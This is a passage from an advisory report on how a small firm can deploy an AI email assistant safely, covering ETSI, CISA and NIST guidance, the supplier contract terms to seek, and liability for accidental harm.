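ETSI marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". It requires keeping logs for security but only recommends analysing them to see whether the model still produces the desired outputs. A firm could therefore meet the standard without measuring how often customers get wrong answers. This is understandable in a security standard, but it makes compliance poor evidence of good average-case behaviour. ETSI also lets deployers consider the cost of each control, and counts a firm that adapts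 a model for its own use as a developer as well as a deployer.

The main American advice for organisations that use agents is the same joint guidance from CISA (2026) and its partners. An assistant that reads everybody's email and searches all the internal files is hardly the low-risk, non-sensitive use that the agencies recommend. The firm could begin with its general enquiries mailbox and its published product manuals. The agencies also suggest that organisations consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive task instead of giving it to an agent. If 60 of the firm's daily replies only give a delivery date, an online tracking page could provide it without a language model.

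NIST has yet to finish its detailed security guidance for agents. Its project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, adapts an existing catalogue of security measures to several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. NIST changed the project's name in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The publication plan in NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) puts the volume on agents last, and NIST expected to complete the series in 2027, which is too late for a firm buying an assistant now.

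None of these documents tells a deployer to finish security work before starting on behaviour, or the reverse. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) asked organisations adopting agents to look for strong model alignment, safety testing and security controls together.

### What a small firm can get from its supplier

Some of the firm's controls depend on the supplier's cooperation. If the supplier replaces the model overnight, for instance, the results of the 500-email test no longer apply. A good contract would therefore give the firm:

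- notice before the model changes, and time to repeat the test on the new version;
- the supplier's own test results and a list of known weaknesses;
- the names of the companies behind the main components, or an AI bill of materials;
- a clear account of where the supplier stores the firm's email, who can read it and whether anyone trains models on it;
- logs that the firm can export;
- prompt warning of a breach, and help in dealing with it;
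- deletion of the firm's data when the contract ends.

Official guidance supports several of these demands. ETSI recommends that developers share their test findings with deployers and let them try new versions in advance. Lai and Spring add that buyers should get a secure product with little or no extra cost or configuration. The firm can quote this to a supplier that charges more for detailed logs or approval controls.

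The firm could decide which components to ask about by adapting Sheh and Geappen's list for an AI system that summarises meetings. The list covers the base model and its training data, any fine-tuning, the information the system looks up, its standing instructions, and the software people use to access it. The firm controls much of the information the assistant looks up and some of its instructions, but has to ask about the rest.

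A large supplier may refuse to negotiate any of this. At £20 a month for each of 200 people, the firm would pay £48,000 a year, which may not cover the supplier's legal costs of negotiating. In the RUSI commentary on supply chains, Melina Beykou argues that end-users may lack contractual leverage and be unable to see what lies behind the product, while suppliers can reasonably reply that they are only one link in a longer chain. Beykou does not measure this, but it fits the incentives.

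The firm can still compare suppliers' standard terms and choose one that already promises notice of model changes. It can ask whether a supplier follows the ETSI standard, which takes one question instead of 20. It could also buy through a trade association, since 50 firms of the same size would bring the supplier £2.4 million a year. A short contract makes it easier to change suppliers, provided that the firm keeps its own copies of the test emails, instructions and logs so that it can test a replacement. If no supplier will give notice of changes, the firm can restrict the assistant to writing drafts, where an unannounced change does less damage.

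The contract may not settle who is responsible for the losses. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* describes a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, on harm that an organisation's own agents cause by accident. The alliance says the law on autonomous systems is unsettled worldwide, and warns that organisations without strict governance, a documented purpose and meaningful human oversight risk liability for negligence. If the assistant sends a customer's private file to a stranger, the firm may have to show that it took reasonable care, and its main evidence would be its test results, approval records and logs.
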